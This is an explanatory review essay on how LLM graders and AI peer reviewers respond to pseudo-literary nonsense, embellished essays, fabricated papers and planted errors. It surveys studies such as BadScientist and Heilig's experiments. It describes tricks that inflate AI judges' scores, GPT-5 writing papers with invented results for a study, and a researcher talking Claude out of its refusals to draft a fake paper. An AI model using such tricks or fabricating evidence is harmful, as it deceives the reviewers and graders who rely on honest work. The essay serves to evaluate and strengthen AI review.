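In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scorer based on GPT-5 models on 545 short answers about handling difficult situations at work or college. The unaltered answers averaged 3.11 on a scale of 1 to 5. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average to 2.82. In an earlier study of a different kind of neural scorer, the same trick had added 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but barely changed the scores.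 Simpler or fancier wording also had little effect, and a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental added only 0.17 points.

Walsh and Ivan also attached answers to the wrong questions. The average score fell to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same one. A student who memorised a good all-purpose answer about teamwork might therefore get some marks for it. The results are encouraging on the whole, but they come from one system designed to ignore writing style, and Walsh and Ivan both work for the company that runs the test.

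General-purpose models may be more lenient. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) gave over 5,000 student essays to six GPT and Llama models with no special training. Compared with human markers, the models gave higher scores to short or underdeveloped essays and lower scores to longer ones with small language errors. They do not seem to share E-rater's bias toward length, but their leniency toward thin essays is worrying in a grader that may receive essays with no real content. The study did not test any nonsense.

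The blog post *I ran over 1,000 API calls to find out how ChatGPT grades* describes a small experiment by the parent of an eleven-year-old. The parent submitted a mediocre essay, dressed up with words like "ergo", phrases from the marking scheme and an invented Stanford study, twenty times to each of four OpenAI models. Three gave it 10 out of 10. The fourth, GPT-5.2, was less affected but still marked it more than 1.5 points higher than the original. A stricter marking scheme didn't help, because it lowered the marks only for the original.

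These models' failure only partly resembles e-rater's failure with BABEL, though the post concludes that they fail in the same way. The dressed-up essay still had an argument, and a marking scheme that rewards evidence gives some reason to credit a citation that the grader can't check. The test also used only one essay. The models rewarded a mixture of style and fabricated evidence, and a version with the fancy words but no invented study would have shown how much each contributed.

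## Do language models praise literary and profound-sounding nonsense?

The closest modern counterpart to the Ern Malley hoax is a series of experiments by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig wrote pseudo-literary nonsense and asked OpenAI's GPT models how good it was. They often called it great, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 news agency report in The Star.

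### From a rainy street to whispering photons

Heilig began with a text that is neither literature nor nonsense: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." From there he made it more and more far-fetched, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality. An early step might turn the second sentence into "Rain ran down his collarbone" (an invented example). By the last steps there was almost no meaning left. One extreme version began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void" and went on to photons "whispering prayers". Götterdämmerung is the twilight of the gods, the eschaton is the end of the world, and a cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, so nothing can bleed through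 one. (Ern Malley's rabbit's foot also caused a haemorrhage, in the lining of a pocket.)

The models rated this version highly, and Heilig found that they consistently preferred nonsense. He repeated the tests many times, so the result does not depend on one odd output. It held for models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's newest at the time. It also held when he turned on their reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, so answering too quickly does not explain the preference. The Star does not give the scores, so it is hard to say how much higher the models rated the nonsense than the plain text.

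One important advantage of Heilig's design over McAuley and Stewart's is that it changes one short text gradually, so a tester can see whether the score keeps rising after the text stops making sense. The two poets sent Harris finished poems and got a single verdict on all of them.

The flat starting text weakens the test. A reader is not wrong to prefer the rain on the collarbone to "It was raining", and even a small preference for the photons is weaker evidence against the models when the alternative has no literary merit. A stronger test would start with a good paragraph by a published but little-known novelist and distort it in the same way. If the distorted version still scored higher, the models would be preferring nonsense to good writing.

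Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he took this to suggest that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and modified the chatbot to recognise them. That is possible, but the later models may instead have learned the phrases from his post or from discussions of it, or "literary experiment" may simply be a natural description of such strange sentences. If the models recognised the phrases, this is contamination, as with Sokal's article.

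### Taste or error?

Literary quality has no answer key, so a defender of the models could argue that Heilig has only found a preference for difficult, dreamlike writing, which many people share. "Photons whispering prayers" would fit in a surrealist poem. The Malley poems make this defence harder to dismiss, since distinguished poets came to admire lines that the hoaxers who wrote them had called worthless.

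The defence doesn't work as well for another of Heilig's experiments, in which he added nonsense to an argument and found that it could raise or lower GPT's evaluation. Suppose the argument is that a town should build a bus lane because buses on the main road are late every morning. Adding a sentence about photons gives no further reason to build the lane, so no theory of poetry can justify a higher rating. A lower rating is easier to defend, because gibberish makes an argument less clear and perhaps less trustworthy. A tester would also need to correct for random variation, as Lukassen and colleagues did.

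A tester can also check whether a model's supposed taste is consistent by having a computer swap the nouns of two strange sentences. Someone who admires one of the sentences should admire it less after the swap. Malley's defenders could at least say which poems they thought were good and which they didn't. If a model gives every such mixture the same high mark, the mark probably reflects the kind of words in the sentence rather than taste.

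Some automated graders rank fiction in a sensible order. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for evaluating the literary quality of stories, gave canonical fiction an average score of 4.02, pulp fiction 3.85 and stories by language models 2.83. Even on emotion, the models' stories scored only 3.36, against 4.04 for the pulp. A grader that gave high marks to anything literary-sounding probably wouldn't produce such a large gap.

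This result is compatible with Heilig's because the machine-written stories in *SAGE* were stories, not strings of impressive words. The difference between the canonical and pulp fiction was also not statistically significant. A model may have already known some of the canonical works, though this is less likely to explain the pulp's high marks.

### Pseudo-profound statements

Psychologists have measured how people rate a related kind of nonsense, which provides a human score for comparison. In 2015 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published a study of "pseudo-profound bullshit", their term for sentences that seem deep but mean nothing. They used sentences made by arranging buzzwords at random in a grammatical order, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." They had 198 people rate such sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating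 was 2.56, between "somewhat profound" (2) and "fairly profound" (3). People with higher verbal intelligence, and people more inclined to deliberate, were better at recognizing the nonsense.

*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and several smaller models, all long since superseded, on 30 of the same nonsense sentences, with ten mundane and ten motivational statements for comparison. GPT-4 rated the nonsense 3.70 on average, close to "definitely profound" and more than a point above the human average.

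The taste defence is difficult to make here because the sentences were generated at random, so, as with SCIgen's papers, no writer's talent could have shown through. Anyone who thinks that GPT-4 was right and the people were wrong has to explain how chance produced so many profound remarks. GPT-4 is also unlikely to have relied on memory. Herrera-Berg and colleagues wrote 30 new sentences by the same method and made 30 more by moving words between the old ones, and the ratings did not differ between the three sets.

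People also overrated the nonsense, although Herrera-Berg and colleagues conclude that people detected it and GPT-4 did not. The researchers treat any rating below 3 as a judgement that a sentence is not profound, but a 2 on this scale means "somewhat profound". On average, people rated random buzzwords about halfway between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, when the right answer was 1.

GPT-4 rated the nonsense, mundane and motivational statements higher than people did, by similar amounts. It also put them in the same order as people did, with the mundane statements lowest and the motivational ones highest. Its high score for the nonsense therefore looks like general leniency, which also leads some LLM judges to give every essay a high mark. Two of the smaller models, Vicuna and Flan-T5, overrated only the nonsense, and Llama-2 overrated it more than the other statements, so these three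 models did favor nonsense in particular. Tk-Instruct gave the nonsense low ratings, but it rated the motivational statements low as well, so it was no better at telling them apart.

Adding one or three examples to the prompt was the only change to the instructions that helped GPT-4. Its ratings of the nonsense fell to about the human level, while its ratings of the mundane and motivational statements did not change significantly. GPT-4 could therefore separate the nonsense from the rest more sharply than its usual scores suggested. The examples may have taught it how to use the scale, or shown it what the researchers were looking for.

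Asking for step-by-step reasoning in seven other prompts made no significant difference. But Herrera-Berg and colleagues had the models give each rating as a single token (a word or word fragment), which left no room to write out any steps, so this result is only limited evidence that reasoning doesn't help. Heilig's tests with reasoning mode are more informative, since his models could reason at length and still preferred the nonsense.

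Earlier models had trouble with the even simpler question of whether a sentence is meaningful at all. Inquirer's *AI models struggle to identify nonsense, says study* reported in 2023 on research that compared models' answers with people's. GPT-2, one of the more sophisticated models tested, generally agreed with people, but every model labelled as meaningful some sentences that people considered gibberish. As with the pseudo-profound sentences, the standard of correctness here is agreement with people. That standard is reasonable for ordinary sentences, which exist to be understood by people, but it would be a poor one for experimental poetry, because the first readers may all be wrong.

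### Do the reasons match the scores?

A grader's explanation might help show whether its scores reflect taste. If a model praises the imagery of a nonsense sentence, the imagery may be the reason for the score. Moëll tested whether such explanations are reliable by making good writing worse in specific ways and checking whether the score changed.

The passages came from Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. Moëll rewrote each one by hand in six ways. For example, the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, "124 was spiteful", became "124 was mean" in the version with simpler vocabulary and "The house at 124 was haunted" in the version with a generic voice. The table shows how much each change lowered the score on average, in points out of 10. DeepSeek R1 scored everything five times, and a second model, Qwen's QwQ, scored it once.

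| Change to the passage | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Flatter rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

R1 often praised "precise vocabulary" and "word choice" in its reasoning about the best texts, yet simplifying the vocabulary lowered its scores less than any other change. Simplifying the sentence structure lowered them nearly seven times as much. Voice shows a similar mismatch. When R1 scored 30 texts on separate qualities, voice distinguished the best writing from the worst less than any other quality did, but removing an author's voice lowered the overall score by more than two points. The drop was 5.7 points for Woolf but only 0.4 for Orwell.

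The explanations were partly right. R1 also emphasised craft, which fits the large effect of sentence structure. Praise for precise words is also technically consistent with a small loss, because "mean" is a precise word too. But a tester can't rely on a model's explanation of its mark. The only way to find out whether a feature affected the mark is to change that feature and submit the text again.

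This part of the study tests whether the model's explanation of its scores matches the scores themselves, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste in writing. Moëll had no human ratings for comparison, however, so the study doesn't show whether people explain their own judgements any better.

Vocabulary had only a small effect in Moëll's experiment, while exotic words helped in Heilig's. This may be because the two experiments changed different things. Moëll removed fancy words from passages that still had a speaker, a rhythm and a scene. Heilig added them to a text that had little else, and he also added metaphors and broke up the sentences. His most extreme version is a string of fragments with no man or street in it. The metaphors or the unusual syntax may have raised the scores as much as the words did. The experiments also used different models from different companies.

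R1 did not score texts highly just because they were hard to read, as e-rater had mistakenly done. The news articles in Moëll's collection were harder than the novels (a US school grade of 12.2 against 7.2 on a standard readability formula), but R1 gave the news only about 6 out of 10.

The exact figures may be unreliable. R1 recognised most of the famous novels, and its knowledge of *Beloved* may have kept the score up when only a few words changed. But the other changes lowered the scores a lot, so recognition can't have been enough to keep them up in every case. One person made all the alterations, and "simpler structure" may have been a more drastic edit than "simpler vocabulary". QwQ's results are especially rough. Its scores fell less when all the changes were made at once than when only the voice was removed, which is unlikely for a stable grader, although a connection error left it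 with four voice scores instead of five.

### Did model judges shape GPT-5's own prose?

GPT-5 itself writes strange metaphors when someone asks it for fiction. In August 2025, Heilig suggested that this was because OpenAI had optimised the model to write text that other language models would rate highly, whether or not people found it coherent.

This is a conjecture, because Heilig inferred GPT-5's training from its output, and several other causes could produce the same prose, including human raters who like metaphor. His finding that GPT models praise nonsense shows that judges with this flaw exist, but not that OpenAI used one to train GPT-5 to write fiction.

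Some indirect evidence suggests that training can create such preferences. Herrera-Berg and colleagues compared Llama-2 with and without RLHF, and the RLHF version consistently rated statements as more profound. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a different verbal habit, its models' habit of mentioning goblins, to a reward signal in training. A faulty reward can therefore affect a model's style, though overusing goblins is a much simpler case than preferring bad metaphors.

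*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) examined more directly what model judges like, using 60 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story by a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one by an older-style model from the same company (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). The judges preferred the reasoning models' stories. They may have favoured text that seemed familiar to them, so the researchers measured each story's perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 16 means that, on average, the model was about as uncertain of each next token as if it had 16 equally likely options.

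In all 60 pairs, the reasoning model's story was less predictable, as measured by perplexity. GPT-5's stories averaged 16.3, compared with 9.5 for GPT-4o's, and DeepSeek-R1's averaged 8.9, compared with 5.1 for DeepSeek-V3's. The judges were therefore not rewarding familiarity. Length does not explain their preference either, since GPT-5's stories were on average 41 words shorter than GPT-4o's, while DeepSeek-R1's were longer than DeepSeek-V3's.

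A judge that rewards surprise would probably also rate Heilig's nonsense highly, because phrases like "eschaton pooling in existential void" are hard to predict. But good fiction is also less predictable than bad fiction, so the judges may have preferred the reasoning models' stories because the stories were better. Giving the judges a third version of each story, made equally surprising by random word substitutions, would help separate the two explanations.

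### Would people do any better?

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, was not involved in Heilig's research. He agreed that the effect could bypass an AI system's judgement, but said it was "not clear" to him that humans were so different. He expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots and biases.

Pennycook's results partly support him. People overrated sentences made of random buzzwords, and GPT-4 overrated them more, so the difference on those sentences is one of degree. People also rated the same metaphors as more meaningful when told that a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them, according to earlier experiments described in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025). That paper compared people with 13 language models and found an authorship bias in both, with a stronger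 bias in the models.

A literary prize provided a less controlled example in 2026. *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* discusses a prize-winning story on the website of the magazine *Granta* that the judges had commended for "lyrical precision". The essay argues that the story is full of nonsensical metaphors and that a language model probably wrote it. But it adds that people write incoherent metaphors too, and that the more troubling question is why human judges gave such writing an award. This is one critic's opinion against that of the judges, whose verdict can be defended as a matter of taste, as GPT's can.

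None of this shows that people would rate Heilig's sentences as highly as the models did. The readers in the authorship experiments saw a famous name, and Harris had Ethel's letter, but Heilig just asked for a score, according to The Star. A researcher could easily test Shevlin's suggestion by giving the same versions of the rainy street to a few hundred people, without names and in random order, to see whether their ratings also rise as the meaning disappears.

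Despite the similarity, Shevlin warned that the effect could leave processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation". He gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

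## Do AI peer reviewers catch fabricated papers and planted errors?

Several research groups have tested the case that worried Shevlin, in which AI systems review scientific papers. Some gave the systems fake papers. Others planted errors in real papers and checked whether the reviews mentioned them.

### Papers about experiments that nobody ran

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had GPT-5 write AI research papers without running any experiments. GPT-5 chose the topics, made up the results, plotted them, and assembled complete papers with citations and professional formatting. Each paper used one of five strategies, or all of them together:

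- claiming huge improvements over the best earlier method
- comparing the new method only with rivals that made it look good, and leaving out the margins of error
- adding precise statistics, tidy tables and promises of code to come
- polishing the terminology, captions and cross-references
- including a theorem whose proof hides a subtle gap

Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers, and the researchers averaged the models' overall scores for each paper. To decide which averages counted as acceptance, they first had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. A cut-off of 7 brought the models' acceptance rate closest to the conference's rate of 32%. The researchers also used a lower cut-off of 6.67, because they estimated that the conference had accepted at least half of the real papers scoring 6.67 or higher. The two cut-offs are one step apart, since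 the average of three whole-number scores can change only in steps of a third.

Exaggeration worked best. Of the papers that claimed huge improvements, 67% passed the stricter cut-off and 82% passed the lower one. Choosing convenient rivals for comparison worked worst, with pass rates of 32% and 49%. Papers that used every strategy fell in between, at 52% and 69%.

Roughly a third of real papers would pass the stricter cut-off, so the least successful fakes passed about as often as real papers, and the most successful passed about twice as often.

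Part of the fakes' advantage may come from GPT-5's prose. In a simulation, *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by language models than to papers written by people. Human checkers then compared 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had strongly preferred the machine-written paper. They judged the human-written paper better in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one better in 33.3%. The sample is small, but the result suggests comparing the fakes with papers that GPT-5 wrote about real experiments, a control that *BadScientist* lacks. If those papers scored as highly as the fakes, the fakes' advantage would come from the writing and not the fabrication.

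### Could a careful reader have caught them?

Jiang and colleagues deliberately had no humans review the fabricated papers, because they wanted to see how the models performed alone. The human decisions in the study all concern real papers, so the 82% doesn't show that AI reviewers are easier to fool than human ones.

Many of the fakes, like the invented trial of night-shift nurses, might well have got past a careful human reviewer too. The AI reviewers saw only the paper and could not run code or ask for the data.

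Some of the strategies did leave evidence that a reader could find in the paper, such as a table without margins of error or a gap in a proof. Yet 54% of the papers with a faulty proof passed the lower cut-off. GPT-5 had tried to make the gaps subtle, so it would help to know how many mathematicians would have found them. The success of exaggerated results is harder to excuse, because an extraordinary improvement over the best existing method should make a reviewer more suspicious.

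At least one reviewer flagged an integrity concern, such as unsupported or invented evidence, in 31% to 52% of the fakes, depending on the strategy. GPT-5 classified the reviews to identify these concerns. Nearly all of them came from o3, while the other two models flagged only 1% to 8% of papers.

The reviewers often gave a passing score to papers they had flagged. Of the fakes o3 flagged, it gave an acceptance-level score to between 26% and 52%, depending on the strategy. For o4-mini the figure is as high as 100%, but it flagged very few papers. The reported percentages imply that it flagged only two of the papers with showy statistics and passed both. The o3 figures are more reliable, but they would be more informative alongside its acceptance rate for fakes it had not flagged. If that rate was much higher, o3's concerns did lower its scores, but often not enough to bring them below the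 acceptance level.

Jiang and colleagues then gave the models 50 fake papers and 50 real ICLR submissions and asked directly whether each was fabricated. The models wrote a normal review along with the label in one version of the test and gave only the label in the other.

| Model | Task | Fakes flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Review and label | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
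| o3 | Label only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini | Review and label | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini | Label only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | Review and label | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Label only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

The paper's summary describes detection as barely better than chance, which would be 50% accuracy. That is fair for most rows but slightly understates o3's performance. Its accuracy of 67% on 100 papers is consistent with a true rate between about 57% and 75%, so o3 could tell the two groups apart to some extent. Its Youden's J was 0.37, while o4-mini's was below zero in both versions.

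But even o3 would be of little use for screening. If a conference received 1,000 papers and ten were fabricated, then at the rates in the table, o3 would flag eight of the fakes and about 445 honest papers.

The reviewers also didn't become stricter when they had to label the papers. The share of papers with an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share passing the stricter cut-off also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures seem to cover real and fabricated papers together, so some of the additional acceptances may have been deserved. The original reviews also seem to have raised integrity concerns about real papers at least as often as about fakes, since 57% is higher than the rate for any group of fakes in the main experiment.

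### A nonsensical biology paper

Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia got a very different result in April 2026, described in *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper*. After a few refusals, he persuaded Claude Opus 4.6 to write a convincing-looking paper that made no sense. The paper claimed to work out how proteins fold from measurements of gene activity in single cells, using a type of neural network best known for generating images. Those measurements show roughly how much of each protein a cell is making, but they contain no information about the shape a protein takes as it folds.

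The paper looked professional, with four invented authors, 35 references to real papers, a theorem, an ethics statement and comparisons with eight real methods. Turner then asked the same model for a detailed conference review in a new chat, where it had no access to the earlier conversation. Claude rated the paper 2 out of 10 and recommended strong rejection.

Turner sent no genuine paper for comparison, so the rejection alone proves little. Claude's reasons are better evidence, because they cite faults that Turner knew the paper had and that anyone with the right training can check. Claude first objected that the biological premise was wrong, and explained why. It also found that the proof was invalid, the results had no margins of error, and three papers cited as recent confirmation were neither recent nor about the same question.

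AI reviewers probably improved between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the fakes also differed. Turner's paper was close to hollow text, since a knowledgeable reader who thought about its central claim could see that it was unsound. Many of the papers in *BadScientist* made sensible claims but supported them with invented numbers. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give Turner's paper to o3 and the *BadScientist* papers to Claude.

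### How many planted errors do human reviewers find?

Medical journals tested human reviewers with planted errors long before language models reviewed papers, and the reviewers missed most of them. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues reported sending 420 reviewers a paper to which they had added eight weaknesses. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected this average.

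Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* with three papers that each contained nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review. In another test, which used a made-up manuscript with deliberate errors, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*.

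These counts make the reviewers look worse than they were. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was sent the paper with eight errors in a *BMJ* test, probably the 1998 one. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the journal that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three flaws and offered to supply more, but the editors never asked for them. Counting only the errors she listed, she missed more than half, but her verdict was correct and three fatal flaws were enough to justify it.

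### How many do AI reviewers find?

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. The other commercial tool, Refine.ink, caught 57 at about $50 a paper, while GPT-5.5 cost 30 cents a paper. Together, the systems caught 93 errors because some caught errors that others missed.

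The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of preregistration (a plan that researchers file publicly before a study) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A reviewer can often find an inserted mistake because it contradicts another passage in the paper. A deletion may leave no contradiction, so the reviewer has to know what a psychology paper should contain to notice what is missing.

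Litvak added deletions to make the test harder, because the models quickly found the errors in the first version. The score of 71 therefore depends partly on how hard Litvak chose to make the test. It also depends on an LLM judge that matched the reviews to the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of the judge's decisions by hand.

GPT-5.5's 71% and the *BMJ* reviewers' 30% are not directly comparable, because the papers and errors were different and no human reviewed Litvak's papers. GPT-5.5 also made about 51 comments on each paper, far more than a busy doctor is likely to write. Only about one comment in seven matched a planted error. Litvak did not check the other comments, many of which may have been right, since the original papers had faults of their own.

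Earlier models found fewer errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 713 errors, each of which undermined a central claim of a machine-learning paper. The best model, GPT-5, located the faulty passage 39.1% of the time when allowed ten guesses and 19.2% when allowed three.

### Instructions and tools

The wording of a review request can matter as much as the choice of model. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and gave the papers to two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when told to check the numbers in the abstract against the tables and the claims about figures against the images.

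Both models could read images, but seeing the figures made them catch fewer errors and give higher scores. When Alharbi supplied only the text, half of the reviews still described figures. These were fairly old models by 2026, but the invented descriptions show that a detailed review doesn't prove a careful reading.

Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI-26 review system on 783 errors they planted in papers from the previous year's conference. The system's more elaborate process caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt asking for the same kind of review. The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and faulty evaluations (75%). It did worst on errors of significance, catching 45%, but this was still well above the single prompt's 26%.

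Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve reviewing systems on 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They made three damaged copies of each paper and kept one clean copy. The 357 planted errors covered mathematics, numbers, citations and more general problems such as contradictions, at three levels of severity. In mathematics, for example, a subtle error was a wrong sign on a minor term, a clear one might be a swapped operation, and a blatant one was an equation whose units made no sense.

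Three general-purpose models reviewed the papers with two prompts. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one had 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the percentage of errors each model caught.

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
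| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

With the short prompt, the best model caught at least five times as many errors as the worst. The long prompt helped the weaker models most. A conference that lets reviewers use "an LLM" without specifying the model or prompt could therefore get very different reviews.

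Tools helped only when the instructions led the model to use them. With the short prompt, Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, only read the paper and replied. It caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors, fewer than the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 multi-line scripts to check the papers' calculations and caught 61.0%, but it still never downloaded a cited paper.

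Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own reviewer, Skepthical, which must retrieve the cited papers and check claims against them. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the other models' training had already covered that literature well. Skepthical, which uses models from three companies, had the highest total in astrophysics, at 70.6%. GPT-5.5 alone reached 68.9% with a shorter version of the long prompt, and the gap is too small to show which is better.

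Detection rates generally rose with the severity of the error. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two small open models trained to review papers missed nearly all errors, including more than 95% of the blatant ones. One of them, OpenReviewer, had also failed to distinguish strong ideas from weak ones in SciStyleBench.

### False alarms

Unlike Litvak and the *BMJ* studies, Zubeldia and colleagues measured false positives, by having the systems review the clean copies. Another model picked out each definite error the reviews reported, and a panel of models or a computer check determined whether it was real.

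Most systems made few false reports. Apart from the two small open models, every system had a false-report rate below 9% in astrophysics, and six of nine were below 10% in machine learning. Skepthical reported 106 problems in the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and only about three were clearly false. The three general-purpose models with the long prompt had the highest rates on the machine-learning papers, from 11.5% to 22.7%.

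The systems were least reliable on mathematics. Of the mathematical errors that the stronger systems reported, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with only 3% of the more general complaints. An editor should therefore check a claimed error in an equation before sending it to the author.

These rates are much lower than o3's 45% false alarm rate in *BadScientist*, which is the share of honest papers it called fabricated. Zubeldia and colleagues instead calculated the share of individual complaints that were wrong, and a long review could contain one bad complaint among many good ones. The task in their study was also easier than spotting invented data.

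A survey of people who received the AAAI reviews, with 5,834 responses, had similar results. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human ones for finding technical errors, but thought they were more likely to contain technical errors themselves and to overemphasize minor issues. The respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews were the AI's, so their opinions may not be typical.

### Generous and harsh reviewers

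AI reviewers also differ widely in how generously they score papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from 12 models with human ratings of 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences. Most of the models rated papers higher than people did. Llama-3.3-70B's ratings were 1.5 to 2.4 points higher on ten-point scales, and two Qwen models and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also especially generous. GPT-5.4 rated papers from the two ICLR conferences about half a point lower than people did.

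*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports the same spread at a 2025 conference for papers written by AI. The average score on a six-point scale was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers gave all three models the same instructions, which they had tuned to make the scores correlate with human ones. Correlation doesn't measure how harsh a reviewer is overall, so the tuning didn't require them to correct for harshness. Papers needed an average of 4.0 to advance, so a typical paper would have passed with Gemini as the only reviewer and failed with GPT-5.

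Alharbi found that the two AI reviewers, working from the text alone, gave nearly the same scores to papers of very different quality. Human reviewers had given average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances, while the AI reviewers' averages for all three groups were between 7.0 and 7.2. This is a more serious problem than consistent harshness or generosity, which a conference can fix by adding or subtracting a constant. Alharbi also had one of the models make the final decisions as editor. It agreed with the conference no more often than a rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6. That rule would have accepted almost everything, since the averages were nearly always above 6.

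An average can also hide opposite effects on different papers. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, rewrote only the abstracts of real papers, in ways an ambitious author might, such as using more technical vocabulary, overstating the contribution or stressing the social value of the work. For most of the AI reviewers, the average score fell slightly, but papers that had first received low scores tended to gain, while papers with high scores tended to lose. Embellishment might therefore help weak papers, whose writers have the most to gain from it.

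Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of the scale could explain part of this pattern, since a paper with the lowest possible score can only go up. Scores may also depend partly on accidents of wording. The low-scoring papers would then include many whose original wording happened to suit the reviewer badly, and almost any rewording would tend to help them. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' output, but this doesn't remove the effect of wording. Scoring plain paraphrases of the same abstracts would show how much of the gain came from the embellishment.

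### Noticing a fault and lowering the score

When o3 raised an integrity concern but still gave a passing score, it did one part of a reviewer's job and not another. A reviewer can be good at finding errors and bad at setting scores, or the reverse, because the tasks are different. To find an error, a reviewer compares a statement with something else, such as a table, a cited paper or general knowledge. To set the score, it has to decide how much the error matters, weigh it against the paper's merits, and compare the result with the standard for acceptance.

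An LLM's score may not match the objections in its review, because the model predicts the score in the same way as it predicts the rest of the text. Published reviews nearly always list some weaknesses, even for papers that the conference accepts, so a serious objection followed by a 7 may fit the pattern of a normal review. This is a plausible explanation for o3's behaviour, but *BadScientist* did not test it.

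Averaging can weaken an objection further. Suppose o3 flags possible fabrication and gives a paper 5, while o4-mini gives it 8 and GPT-4.1 gives it 7. The average is 6.67, so the paper passes the lower cut-off even though the one reviewer that flagged the problem lowered its score.

The AAAI system dropped some of its findings while combining and revising them for the final review. Its separate stage for judging significance caught 53% of the planted errors in significance, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

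Human reviewers show the same gap. In the 1998 study, reviewers who did not know the authors' names found as many weaknesses as those who did, but their odds of recommending rejection were about half as high. That estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be close to zero. In the later *BMJ* study, the error that reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection had found it, compared with less than 40% of the rest, but some reviewers found it and still did not reject the paper. According to ASAPbio's summary of the trial, training made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, but its benefit for finding errors was no longer apparent after six months.

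A harsh score is equally poor evidence that a reviewer has found anything. GPT-5.4 could rate papers lower than people do without noticing more of their faults. To check whether a reviewer is responding to faults or is just harsh, a tester needs its scores for a clean copy and a damaged copy of the same paper. A drop from 8 for the clean copy to 5 for the damaged one would show a response to the damage, which a 5 for both would not. The tester should then compare the drop in score when the review names the planted error with the drop when it doesn't. Alharbi had clean and damaged copies of the same papers, but reported scores for the clean ones and detection rates for the damaged ones, so this comparison has yet to be made.

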